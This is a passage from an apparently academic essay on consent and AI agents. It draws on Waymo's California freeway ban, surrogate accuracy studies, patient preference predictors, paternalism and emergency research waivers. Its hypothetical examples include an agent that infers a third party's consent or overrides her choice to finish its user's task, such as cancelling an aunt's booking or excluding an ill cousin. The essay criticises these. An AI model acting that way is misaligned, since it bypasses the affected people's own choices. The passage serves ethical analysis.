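A community can also withdraw its permission. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past police holding back traffic. The DMV, which had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From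 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the Highway 101 incidents, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its overall record is also good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, that figure implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and the difference is even larger for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

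An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

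If these cars injure fewer people on average, that may be a reason not to make them wait for permission, since pedestrians already have to accept more dangerous human drivers. This reason may be weaker for a construction worker behind a closed freeway lane, because the average may not reflect the danger that worker faces. Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small share of its driverless miles.

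Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and which dangers matter most. If lower risk removed the need for permission, Waymo could make that judgement from its own figures and keep driving. The Zurich researchers made a similar judgement when they decided their experiment was safe enough to run without asking anyone.

Lower risk is still a strong reason for the state to give permission. If passengers who would have taken a robotaxi ride the freeway with human drivers instead, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The DMV may have made a mistake, and Waymo can argue that it did, but the company is not entitled to ignore the order.

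AI agents do not have this kind of permission. Waymo's permit covers a named company and can restrict where its cars drive, and the DMV changed it within days of the incidents. An agent that writes emails or changes bookings usually needs no permit. On Steel's argument, it still has the community's permission as long as it follows the law.

### Slow laws, foreign recipients and outvoted minorities

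Steel's argument in effect treats the absence of a law as permission. This is fairly plausible for medical research, which governments have regulated for decades, so a gap in the rules may reflect a decision to leave something alone. A gap in the law on AI agents more likely means that no legislature has considered the matter. If agents first became able to do something last month, people won't have had time to lobby against it.

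Steel's defenders could answer that general laws on fraud, privacy and property already apply to agents, and that legislatures sometimes act early, as the EU did with its AI Act. General laws deal well with an agent that steals, but they help less when thousands of agents each send a clinic one polite, lawful request. The newer an activity is, the less the absence of a law shows about what the community has accepted.

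Agents also reach people who have no vote where the user lives. A trial in a village mainly affects the village, although Weijer and colleagues note that even a local anti-smoking campaign reaches people who are passing through. The reunion agent might write to an uncle in Brazil and a niece in Poland. It could follow the law of each recipient's country, much as researchers follow local law, and software may be better than people at keeping track of the differences.

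This does not help when one action affects everyone at once. The family has one shared mailbox, and the agent either searches it or does not. If the search has to satisfy the law of every country where a relative lives, the strictest law governs the search for all of them. If two countries impose incompatible duties, such as keeping a record and deleting it, the agent faces the same problem Steel did with his pedestrian and his neighbour.

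The most serious objection is that a majority may permit something that harms a few. Most Californians will never repair a freeway, and most people have nothing in a shared mailbox that they badly want to hide. A vote to let agents read such mailboxes could pass easily, even though it would expose people with an illness or a violent former partner. The veto proposed by Dong and colleagues helps a minority only if the group is large enough and its members have the same preferences. People with secrets are often few, and they may not know about one another.

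Collective permission therefore suits matters that people cannot decide separately best, such as a speed limit or the date of a reunion. It is a poor substitute for consent when each person could be asked about something that is hers to control. In a family vote on the mailbox, the cousin would have to tell everyone that she was ill to explain why her objection mattered.

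## Deciding for people who cannot consent, and the charge of paternalism

The reunion guests can argue about the date and vote on it, but the grandfather has dementia and may be unable to follow the argument. The agent's new plan would put him in a car with a stranger at an unfamiliar hour. If the rule requires his own consent and he cannot give it, the agent must not change his journey. If it is enough that he would have agreed, somebody has to work out what he would have agreed to. Doctors face this problem every day, and they cannot avoid it by doing nothing, because leaving a patient untreated is also a decision about her.

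### How medicine decides for patients without capacity

A man with dementia may have the capacity to choose his lunch but not to decide about an operation. Many patients lack the capacity they need. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) combined 58 studies and found that 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric settings could not make decisions about treatment or admission. The medical figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%), and an earlier review gave 26% for medical inpatients, according to *Decisions, decisions* (Today's Hospitalist, 2019). *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions...* (I.M. Matters, 2010) reports a study of 3,746 people who had died aged 60 or over, about 30% of whom had needed a treatment decision near death that they could not make themselves.

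Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the usual order of standards:

1. Doctors and relatives follow the patient's own earlier instructions, ideally from an advance directive, a document she wrote while she had capacity.
2. If she left none, a surrogate, usually a relative, uses substituted judgment and tries to choose what she would have chosen.
3. If she never had capacity, or nobody knows what she valued, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses what would benefit her most.

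Suppose a woman in a coma may need a ventilator. If she refused ventilation in a directive that covers her situation, her doctors should not use one. If she left no directive but often told her son that she would hate to depend on a machine, he should refuse for her, even if he would want the ventilator himself. If nobody knows anything about her, the decision depends on her chance of recovery and how much she would suffer.

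A directive comes first partly because it is better evidence than a son's memory. Funer and Hempeler also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who think that calling a directive evidence leaves out its main function. They call it "performative", meaning that the woman made a decision by signing it, whereas her remarks to her son only show what she preferred. A directive, unlike substituted judgment, therefore resembles consent or refusal given in advance. But many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave one too vague to settle the question.

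### How often surrogates are right

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate chose correctly, so they use hypothetical cases. They ask a patient what treatment she would want in a situation such as a long coma after a stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

The main systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they were more accurate in scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than in those involving dementia (58%). A later review of dementia studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, but the results ranged from 33% to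 100%.

Other accounts say that surrogates do no better than chance. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* says this is often true, but only of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates. The same results can also support either description, depending on how researchers measure agreement.

A study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how. It put four hypothetical choices to 200 pairs, who agreed 76.5% of the time overall. In the first scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 96% of the pairs agreed. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would. If the surrogates had given the same answers but been paired with patients at random, the expected rate of agreement would have been

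0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951.

A statistic called kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most by which it could:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, about joining a clinical trial, the patients were more divided, and kappa was −0.02. The surrogates did well on the drug mainly because almost all the patients wanted it. Five of the 200 patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified only one of them.

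An agent could get a high score in the same way. If 96% of people don't mind receiving a certain kind of message, an agent that assumes everyone agrees will be right 96% of the time. But it will be wrong about everyone who would have refused, and those are the people a consent rule most needs to protect.

Surrogates' accuracy is hard to improve. The 2006 review found that they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand. However, the dementia review lists a 1994 study that linked earlier discussions to a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher. A single informal chat may not be enough to improve accuracy.

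Some surrogates put their own wishes in place of the patient's. *Research Advance Directives* describes a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates made judgments that reflected what they themselves wanted for the patient. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from a different attitude to risk, even when they understood what their partner wanted.

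*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares how accurately surrogates and a crude rule predict patients' treatment preferences. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if and only if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so if accuracy were all that mattered, there would be little reason to have a daughter decide instead of the rule. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it.

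### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of a patient's age, religion, education and so on usually want. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a model trained on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Her family or doctors could then ask the model what she would want.

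Earp's group has not yet finished a prototype. The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The study covered only one treatment and did not train a language model on anyone's emails, so it is weak evidence of how well the personalised version would work.

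| Who or what made the prediction | Decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in the 2006 review | Mostly life-sustaining treatment | 68% |
| Surrogates in the same review, dementia scenarios only | Treatment for a patient with dementia | 58% |
| Surrogates in Shalowitz and colleagues' comparison | Life-saving treatment, easier scenarios | 78.4% |
| The 1% rule | The same scenarios | 78.5% |
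| The Swiss models | Resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |

The scenarios differ, so the Swiss result does not show that the models are worse than the 1% rule.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to all the published criticisms they could find. One criticism is that nobody could check a model's predictions of what a patient wants, since she can no longer say. They answer that this is equally true of human surrogates' predictions. Researchers can still compare the two by asking people who have capacity, including some who are about to lose it, and seeing which method predicts their answers better. Another is that a language model may change its answer when someone words the question more politely. Earp and colleagues accept that this needs systematic testing, but point out that wording affects people's judgments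 too.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better testing would not rescue the proposal. A personalised predictor is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence of the patient's own values. If her messages contain such evidence, her family would learn more by reading them, because training a model on a message removes the information about when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns it learned from other people. It might predict that she would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. Even if the prediction happened to be right, it would not be based on her values, and her family might believe it because it sounded like her.

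Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's writings. Her "patient preference retriever" would find relevant statements, quote them with their dates and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements meant.

The claim that predictors are unnecessary seems too strong. A woman might leave hundreds of small hints about how she feels about risk, pain and dependence. None would settle the question alone, but a model might combine them better than an exhausted family could. Earp and colleagues cited a study in which models that could read interview transcripts inferred people's preferences correctly 84% of the time. Marchegiani replies that those models could read the transcripts as they answered, whereas a personalised predictor would have only what it retained from training. This is a good objection to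 one design, but it also suggests that a model that could consult the patient's writings as it answered might do well. Her other criticism is harder to meet, because a family cannot tell from a fluent answer whether any evidence supports it.

Funer and Hempeler would rather use digital tools to help people write directives. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that across 11 randomised trials, other programmes with this aim roughly quadrupled the odds that someone would complete a directive. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that predictive software draft a person's directive while she can still correct and approve it, which would make the prediction her own decision.

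People might also agree in advance to the use of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one to help with decisions if a car accident left them without capacity. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but they commonly thought surrogates should control how treatment decisions are made.

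### The charge of paternalism

An AI agent would usually know much less about a third party than a family knows about a patient. Critics of consent rules can therefore argue as follows:

1. Some of the people an agent affects cannot consent, and others will not answer in time.
2. To act at all in these cases, the agent must estimate what they would accept.
3. The estimate depends on the agent's own judgment about what is good or acceptable for them.
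4. Replacing a person's choice with a judgment about what is good for her is paternalism.
5. So a rule meant to protect people's choices ends up authorising paternalism.

Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a person for her own good only when she lacks capacity or her choice is not properly informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides an informed, voluntary choice by a person who has capacity. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of soft paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knew the danger and chose to cross anyway, pulling him back for his own good would be hard paternalism.

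When a surrogate applies the best-interests standard to a patient who has never had capacity, the decision is paternalistic only in the soft sense, and few people object. The charge of paternalism is more serious if the person could have decided for herself. Suppose the agent reads about the cousin's illness and leaves her off the guest list so that she can rest. She can judge whether she is well enough for a party, so the agent has taken that choice from her for her own good.

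The third premise is doubtful. Substituted judgment means choosing what the person would choose, which may differ from what is good for her. An agent can correctly predict that a man would accept a long and uncomfortable journey to see his family without judging that the journey is good for him. But the premise becomes more plausible when there is little evidence about the person, because the decision must then rely on something else. Human surrogates often rely on their own wishes, and a language model may rely on what other people want.

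The fourth premise is a fair definition, but it does not fit most of what agents do to third parties. If the agent infers from the aunt's emails that she would not mind losing her deposit, it does so because her nephew wants to move the reunion, not for her sake. It has bypassed her choice for somebody else's benefit. That is harder to excuse than paternalism, because a doctor who overrides a patient for her own good is at least trying to help her.

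In medicine, nobody would use substituted judgment for the aunt, because she has capacity and can be reached by email. The second premise also leaves out the option of waiting. Doctors often cannot wait, but an agent that gets no reply about a hall booking can usually leave the booking alone.

The strict consent rule avoids the simplest form of the paternalism charge, because it forbids the agent to act without actual agreement. But if nobody else may agree on the grandfather's behalf, no agent may ever arrange a journey for him, even one he would love. Supporters of the rule therefore need to let somebody speak for him and explain how that differs from relying on the agent's guess.

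### Why hypothetical consent is not consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". This counts against the natural suggestion that the grandfather has in a sense consented, because he would have agreed if he had been able to. Dworkin imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. If someone had offered him $100 for it on Monday, he would have accepted. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. The other person cannot insist on buying it for $100 on Wednesday just because Dworkin would have sold it on Monday.

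Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, treat consent as a power to waive a right, which a person uses only if she actually communicates her agreement. Someone who merely would have consented has not communicated agreement, so she has not waived any right.

A person's likely answer can still matter when nobody has asked her. If a man borrows a friend's ladder while she is away, and she would gladly have lent it, she has less to complain about than if she would have refused. She may still say that he should have asked. Her hypothetical consent makes the wrong smaller, but it does not give him permission, as her actual consent would have.

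Whether someone would be likely to consent also depends on what they are offered and told. The aunt might agree to cancel the hall if her nephew repaid the deposit, refuse if he did not, and agree reluctantly if she learned that everyone else had agreed. An agent that infers her consent has to assume one version of the request, and if its task is to move the reunion, it has a reason to assume one she would accept.

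Substituted judgment is better understood as a way to make a decision that respects the patient than as a way to discover that she has consented. The surrogate's authority to decide must therefore come from something other than her consent. The law is one possible source, but *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to act as Surrogates* argues that this authority rests mainly on independent moral reasons for families to take the role. An AI agent has no comparable relationship with the people in its user's address book.

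### Limits on what people can consent to

Even actual consent does not make every act permissible. Segal and Wendler describe a study in which ten competent adults each face a 50% risk of death, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. They think it would be wrong to run the study even if all ten agreed and so many people had the illness that the expected benefits outweighed the deaths. Consent also cannot make it permissible to enslave someone or play Russian roulette with her.

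They offer two explanations. Under their Interest Principle, consent cannot permit something if people are better off without the power to permit it. The power to agree to slavery, for example, would harm those who used it by mistake far more than it could benefit anyone else. Under their Respect Principle, consent cannot permit something if it would be disrespectful to treat a person as able to agree to it. Respecting someone means taking all her important interests seriously, including both her safety and her control over her life.

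Neither principle limits consent to choices that are good for the person. Segal and Wendler reject that limit because it would stop people from making sacrifices for others, or even buying something at a bad price. They apply their principles to people who volunteer for a kidney biopsy for research, which carries an estimated risk of death between 0.0125% and 0.3%. Donating a kidney carries a risk of about 0.03% to 0.06%. People have a strong interest in being able to take risks of this size to help others, so Segal and Wendler conclude that volunteers can validly consent to the biopsy.

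Segal and Wendler can say that the limit is not hard paternalism because it does not override anyone's valid consent, since people never had the power to consent to a 50% risk of death for so little benefit. But the Interest Principle explains the limit by what is better for people who might choose badly, which is very close to a paternalist's reason. Libertarians reject such limits because they think competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. Segal and Wendler acknowledge that Eyal and Steel also deny any absolute upper limit on risk.

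If Segal and Wendler are right, even a rule based entirely on actual consent requires some judgments about what is good for people, so a critic of consent rules cannot treat every such judgment as a reason to reject a rule. But this does not support letting an agent infer consent. Inferring consent makes the agent less cautious, because it permits something a person has not agreed to, whereas a limit on consent makes the agent more cautious by forbidding something she has agreed to.

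Most of an agent's tasks fall well within these limits. A person can validly agree to let an agent move a party or share her address. It is less clear that she could give somebody else's agent permanent control of her money and messages, with no right to change her mind.

### Refusals, conflicts of interest and evidence

Supporters of a consent rule can answer the charge of paternalism by restricting who may decide for another person and on what grounds. The simplest restriction is that a known refusal is binding. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026), a young person with capacity is normally entitled to have doctors respect a refusal of a heart transplant, however much good the operation would do. Courts have sometimes overridden such refusals by minors, but the principle is firm for adults. If a guest has told the family not to let software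 handle her travel, the agent may not infer that she would make an exception for this reunion.

Refusals are harder to interpret when a person has only some capacity to decide. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old who refused a heart transplant and wanted to go home. In such cases, they consider how well the child understands the decision, how serious and permanent its effects would be, and how much distress overriding her would cause. A treatment that would help in theory may not be worth giving if doctors would have to restrain her repeatedly. Hannah's case is based on that of a real girl who later had the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind.

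This restriction protects only people whose refusal the agent knows about. Most third parties have never thought to refuse, so the agent can infer very little from their silence. Statements can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable over time. If a person still has capacity, the agent can ask whether she has changed her mind, and it should not decide for itself that she has.

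People who stand to gain from consent should also not give it on someone else's behalf. Medicine does not always follow this rule, since a son who decides about his mother's treatment may also inherit her house. Excluding every relative with something to gain would leave decisions about many patients to strangers who know nothing about them. But the son should at least be trying to decide for his mother, and doctors can question a choice that seems to serve only him.

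An agent that infers consent for its user's task has a more direct conflict. It works for the user, who wants the task done, and inferring consent removes an obstacle to doing it. A more accurate model would not solve this, because someone still has to decide how much doubt is too much. The surrogates interviewed about predictors similarly worried that hospitals might use the predictors to deny expensive care. Someone other than the user should therefore speak for the third party when the user's interests and the third party's may conflict, and the agent should ask that person without pressing for a particular answer.

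The last restriction is that an inference must rest on evidence about this person. A rule about what most people want can never identify someone who wants something unusual for her own reasons, although the 1% rule matched the surrogates without any such evidence. Even the stroke surrogates, who were supposed to know their patients, identified only one of the five who would refuse the drug. An agent could meet this restriction as Marchegiani's retriever does, by showing a surrogate the person's own words and letting the surrogate interpret them.

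Evidence about a person is often private. To find out whether the cousin would mind its reading about her health, an agent could search years of her messages to her relatives, but that would intrude on her more than reading about her health would. A patient might agree in advance to such a search of her own records, but a third party has not agreed to one, so the agent should rely on what she has chosen to tell the user, or ask somebody who already knows her.

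### The grandfather's journey

The agent should not assume that the grandfather lacks capacity just because he has dementia. He may be unable to compare two Saturdays but still able to say whether he is willing to ride with a driver he has never met. Someone he trusts should explain the plan simply and ask him. If he understands and refuses, the agent should find another driver or leave his journey as it was.

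If he cannot understand the question, the family should look for anything he decided earlier. He is unlikely to have written a directive about cars, but he may have appointed someone to make decisions for him. If he has not, a relative who knows him well could act as his surrogate. The surrogate should not be the grandson who is moving the reunion, because he wants the new date to work and so has a reason to conclude that any available driver would do.

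The aunt is an imperfect alternative because she loses her deposit if the date changes, which gives her a reason to say that the new arrangements would upset him. The family can reduce this problem by settling the date and the deposit first, so that she has no obvious stake in who drives him or when he leaves.

Substituted judgment and best interests could lead the aunt to different decisions. He might once have laughed at the idea of missing a reunion because of an unfamiliar driver, but now he may spend the journey terrified. Earp and colleagues say that decision-makers should ask about an incapacitated patient's present attitudes, both as clues to the patient's earlier wishes and because those attitudes may deserve consideration themselves. Either way, the aunt has to give weight to his fear, and she should remember that surrogates in the dementia scenarios were right only 58% of the time.

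She may not have to choose between his past wishes and his present comfort. The agent could ask a relative he recognises to travel with him, or find a driver he already knows, and keep the original car booked until the aunt agrees to the change. If he is frightened when the car arrives, a surrogate's consent from the week before does not justify forcing him into it.

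## Acting without consent in emergencies and under waivers

The family has days to find someone who can speak for the grandfather, but the guest whose message broke off may have only minutes. An agent that could act only on evidence of her own wishes would have to wait, because it doesn't know whether she would want an ambulance. Doctors who lack such evidence still treat unconscious strangers without consent. Researchers also enrol such people in trials without consent, under much stricter conditions.

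### Treating patients who cannot answer

A doctor may begin treatment without consent if the decision is urgent, the patient cannot take part in it and no surrogate is available. According to LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, the rule is based on the assumption that a reasonable person would not want to miss necessary care because she was too ill to consent.

Treating an unconscious patient in an emergency is usually justified by "presumed consent", but she has not agreed to anything. Her doctor may know nothing about her values, so he cannot choose as she would have and relies instead on what nearly everyone wants. He can act on that basis because she may die while he waits and the treatment is for her benefit, but an agent could not cancel the aunt's booking on the same basis.

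The presumption no longer holds if the doctor learns that this patient would refuse. If a woman carries a card refusing blood transfusions, her refusal still applies when she is unconscious.

Resistance during the emergency is harder to interpret. In *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), hospital staff restrained and sedated a patient to carry out a procedure, and the patient sued for battery. The trial court would not let the hospital rely on the emergency exception, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court held that it applied. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* adds that patients, especially drunk ones, often fight an examination. The ruling makes sense if a patient has lost the capacity to refuse, but it also gives staff a reason to treat resistance as a sign of confusion.

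The exception lasts only as long as the emergency. Once the patient wakes or a relative arrives, the doctor should explain what has happened and ask for consent to any further treatment. According to LSU Law, the main abuse of the exception is using it for routine care of people who permanently lack capacity, who should have a guardian instead. An agent could not use the exception to change the grandfather's car, since his dementia is not an emergency.

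### Eight conditions for emergency research

A doctor who treats an unconscious patient chooses the treatment that seems best for her. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, and the results mostly help future patients. Someone who would certainly want doctors to save her life might not want to be in an experiment.

But without research, doctors keep guessing which treatments work. Jonathan Casey, who led the sedative trial described below, says in Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Study shows sedative choice could improve outcomes for breathing tube patients* (2025) that hospitals give patients treatments every day that no rigorous study has evaluated. Some of these treatments may be harmful. The American Medical Association's ethics code makes the same point about emergency medicine, and its *Research on Emergency Medical Interventions* (2022) accepts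 experimental treatment in some emergencies, with special safeguards.

US regulators provided for such research in 1996. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) calls the new rule, the exception from informed consent, "narrow". Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, list eight conditions that a trial must meet:

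1. The patients' lives are in danger and they need urgent treatment.
2. The available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
3. Finding out whether the treatment is safe and effective requires scientific evidence.
4. The patients' condition prevents them from consenting.
5. Treatment has to start before a legal representative can consent.
6. Researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
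7. Taking part could directly benefit the patients.
8. Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.

The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* does not cover a trial just because patients are unconscious when treatment begins. Researchers studying a complication of planned surgery, for example, could ask patients before the operation. The regulation also requires direct benefit, which stops researchers from using dying patients purely for other people's sake. The risks can be more than minimal, but they must be reasonable given the patients' condition and what is known about the standard and experimental treatments.

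A review board decides whether a trial qualifies, and a doctor who is not involved in the trial has to agree. Researchers must use evidence to estimate how long treatment can wait, and commit to spending that time looking for the patient's representative. If they cannot find one, they should try to reach another relative and ask whether that person objects to the patient taking part. An independent committee monitors the trial. If a board rejects a trial, the sponsor has to tell the FDA and any other board reviewing a similar study, which makes it harder for the sponsor to find a more lenient board.

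The regulation also requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities where they will enrol people. They must publicly announce their plans, with the risks and expected benefits, before the trial and publish the results afterwards. They must tell each patient about the trial as soon as they can and explain that she may leave at any time without penalty. If she is still incapacitated, they must tell her representative or family instead.

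### The trial of ketamine against etomidate

Doctors normally sedate critically ill patients before inserting a breathing tube, and many American hospitals use either etomidate or ketamine. Etomidate suppresses the adrenal glands for one to three days, and some doctors feared that this increased deaths. Ketamine occasionally causes a severe fall in blood pressure. Earlier trials had conflicting results, so between April 2022 and August 2025 researchers at six US hospitals randomly assigned 2,365 patients to one drug or the other.

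DeMasi, Imhoff and colleagues (2025) write in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for a Multicenter Randomized Trial* that staff asked for written consent beforehand whenever feasible. Otherwise, the clinician about to insert the tube checked that the patient was eligible and opened a sealed envelope naming the drug. The trial excluded anyone who had declined or who wore an opt-out bracelet, which people could request through the trial's website. Clinicians also excluded 244 patients who they thought needed a particular drug and 347 who needed the tube too urgently to wait for the trial's procedures, according to The Bottom Line's *RSI*.

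The choice of drug made no clear difference to survival. *Ketamine or Etomidate for Tracheal Intubation of Critically Ill Adults* (2025) reports that 28.1% of the ketamine group and 29.1% of the etomidate group died in hospital within 28 days. But 22.1% of the ketamine patients had what the researchers called cardiovascular collapse while doctors inserted the tube, compared with 17.0% of the etomidate patients. Most of these patients needed new or stronger drugs to raise their blood pressure. At the etomidate group's rate, about 60 fewer ketamine patients would have collapsed.

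Most of those 60 people probably never agreed to take that risk. But doctors at these hospitals already used both drugs, so some of the 60 would have received ketamine anyway, and nobody had yet established that it was worse for blood pressure. The case for the exception is strongest here because the trial replaced a doctor's habit with a random choice between two ordinary treatments. The case is weaker for trials of unapproved drugs or devices, which have also used the exception.

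### Consulting the public and telling patients

Lewis and colleagues describe how the researchers prepared the public through community consultation, a conversation meant to influence the trial's design, and public disclosure, an announcement. For the consultation, staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. They also held nine town halls attended by 156 people and nine smaller sessions with 82 people, including patients who had been intubated. About 96% of those surveyed agreed that the trial was important, and 92% accepted or were indifferent to enrolment without consent.

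People at the town halls wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they had been in a trial. At a session for Black participants, people recalled past research abuses and asked the team to work deliberately at earning trust. The researchers revised their leaflets and how they trained staff to approach families, but they did not count the changes, so it is hard to tell how much the consultation affected the trial.

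The announcements reached far more people, but most of them probably learned very little. Social media advertisements drew about 1.2 million views for $8,291. At the five hospitals that reported clicks, only about 1.4% of views led to one. People who scrolled past the advertisement would not have learned how to get a bracelet, so only a small, well-informed minority could in practice use the right to opt out.

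All this took an average of 139 staff hours and $18,822 per site, not counting the coordinating centre's work. Staff estimated their hours from memory. Other trials have spent $50,000 to $60,000 per site and taken up to three years. In the first 20 years of the rule, only 41 randomised trials registered plans to use it. Some experts think the cost and complexity have slowed emergency research. If so, the safeguards also burden patients, because doctors continue to give them untested treatments.

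### What a survey can show about people nobody asked

The 92% figure combines people who agreed with people who did not mind. If the remaining 8% matches the share of enrolled patients who would have objected, that would be about 190 people. Unlike a bracelet, the survey cannot identify which patients they are.

Earlier surveys found less support. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected responses from 42,448 people consulted about 27 trials. Support depended heavily on the question:

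| What people were asked to accept | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Research without consent in principle | 58.4% |
| Enrolment of a family member | 68.6% |
| Their own enrolment | 73.0% |
| The trial taking place in their community | 86.5% |

Oddly, many people would accept a particular trial in their community but not the principle behind it, and survey wording may be part of the reason. Some surveys asked people whether they would "want" a treatment, and others whether they would "be okay with being included". The FDA has never said how much support a trial needs, so researchers can choose mild wording without knowing what result would count as a refusal.

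The people who answer also differ from the people who end up in the trials.

| Group | Share of people surveyed | Share of patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, earlier US trials | 16.7% | 29.3% |
| Men, earlier trials | 42.9% | 65.6% |
| Black people, intubation trial | 25.9% | About 25% |
| Women, intubation trial | 54.7% | About 42% |

The intubation researchers' respondents matched the patients much more closely on race but were still younger, with a median age of 44 against about 60. Such gaps between respondents and patients matter because Feldman and colleagues found lower approval in groups with more men or more Black respondents. They compared whole groups, so they could not tell how an individual's race or sex affected the answer. Even so, the overall figures probably overstate support among the people most likely to be enrolled.

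Even a perfectly representative survey would show at most that a policy is acceptable to most people like the patients, which is closer to a weak form of collective permission than to consent. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* notes that regulators never clearly defined what consultation was for. The AMA says that consultation can address some, but not all, of the concerns about such research.

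### Waivers for low-risk research

Researchers sometimes skip consent even though participants are conscious and could answer. US rules, as described by Largent and colleagues, let a review board waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, would not be practicable otherwise and does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Researchers who use identifiable information must also show that they could not practicably do without it. Where appropriate, they tell people about the study afterwards.

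One such study randomly assigned 450 patients at US community health centres to usual care or to a programme of letters, calls and home test kits for bowel cancer. In the programme, 82.2% of patients completed screening, compared with 37.3% in usual care. If the researchers had asked for consent, the request would have reminded everyone about screening and spoiled the comparison.

*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 guidelines on waiving consent outside emergencies. All 14 require that the research pose minimal risk and that it would be impracticable if researchers had to ask for consent. They differ on what "impracticable" means. The main international guideline does not accept mere inconvenience as a reason, but a British draft allows a waiver if consent would be a "disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources".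 The EU's provision covers only trials that assign treatments to groups rather than individuals.

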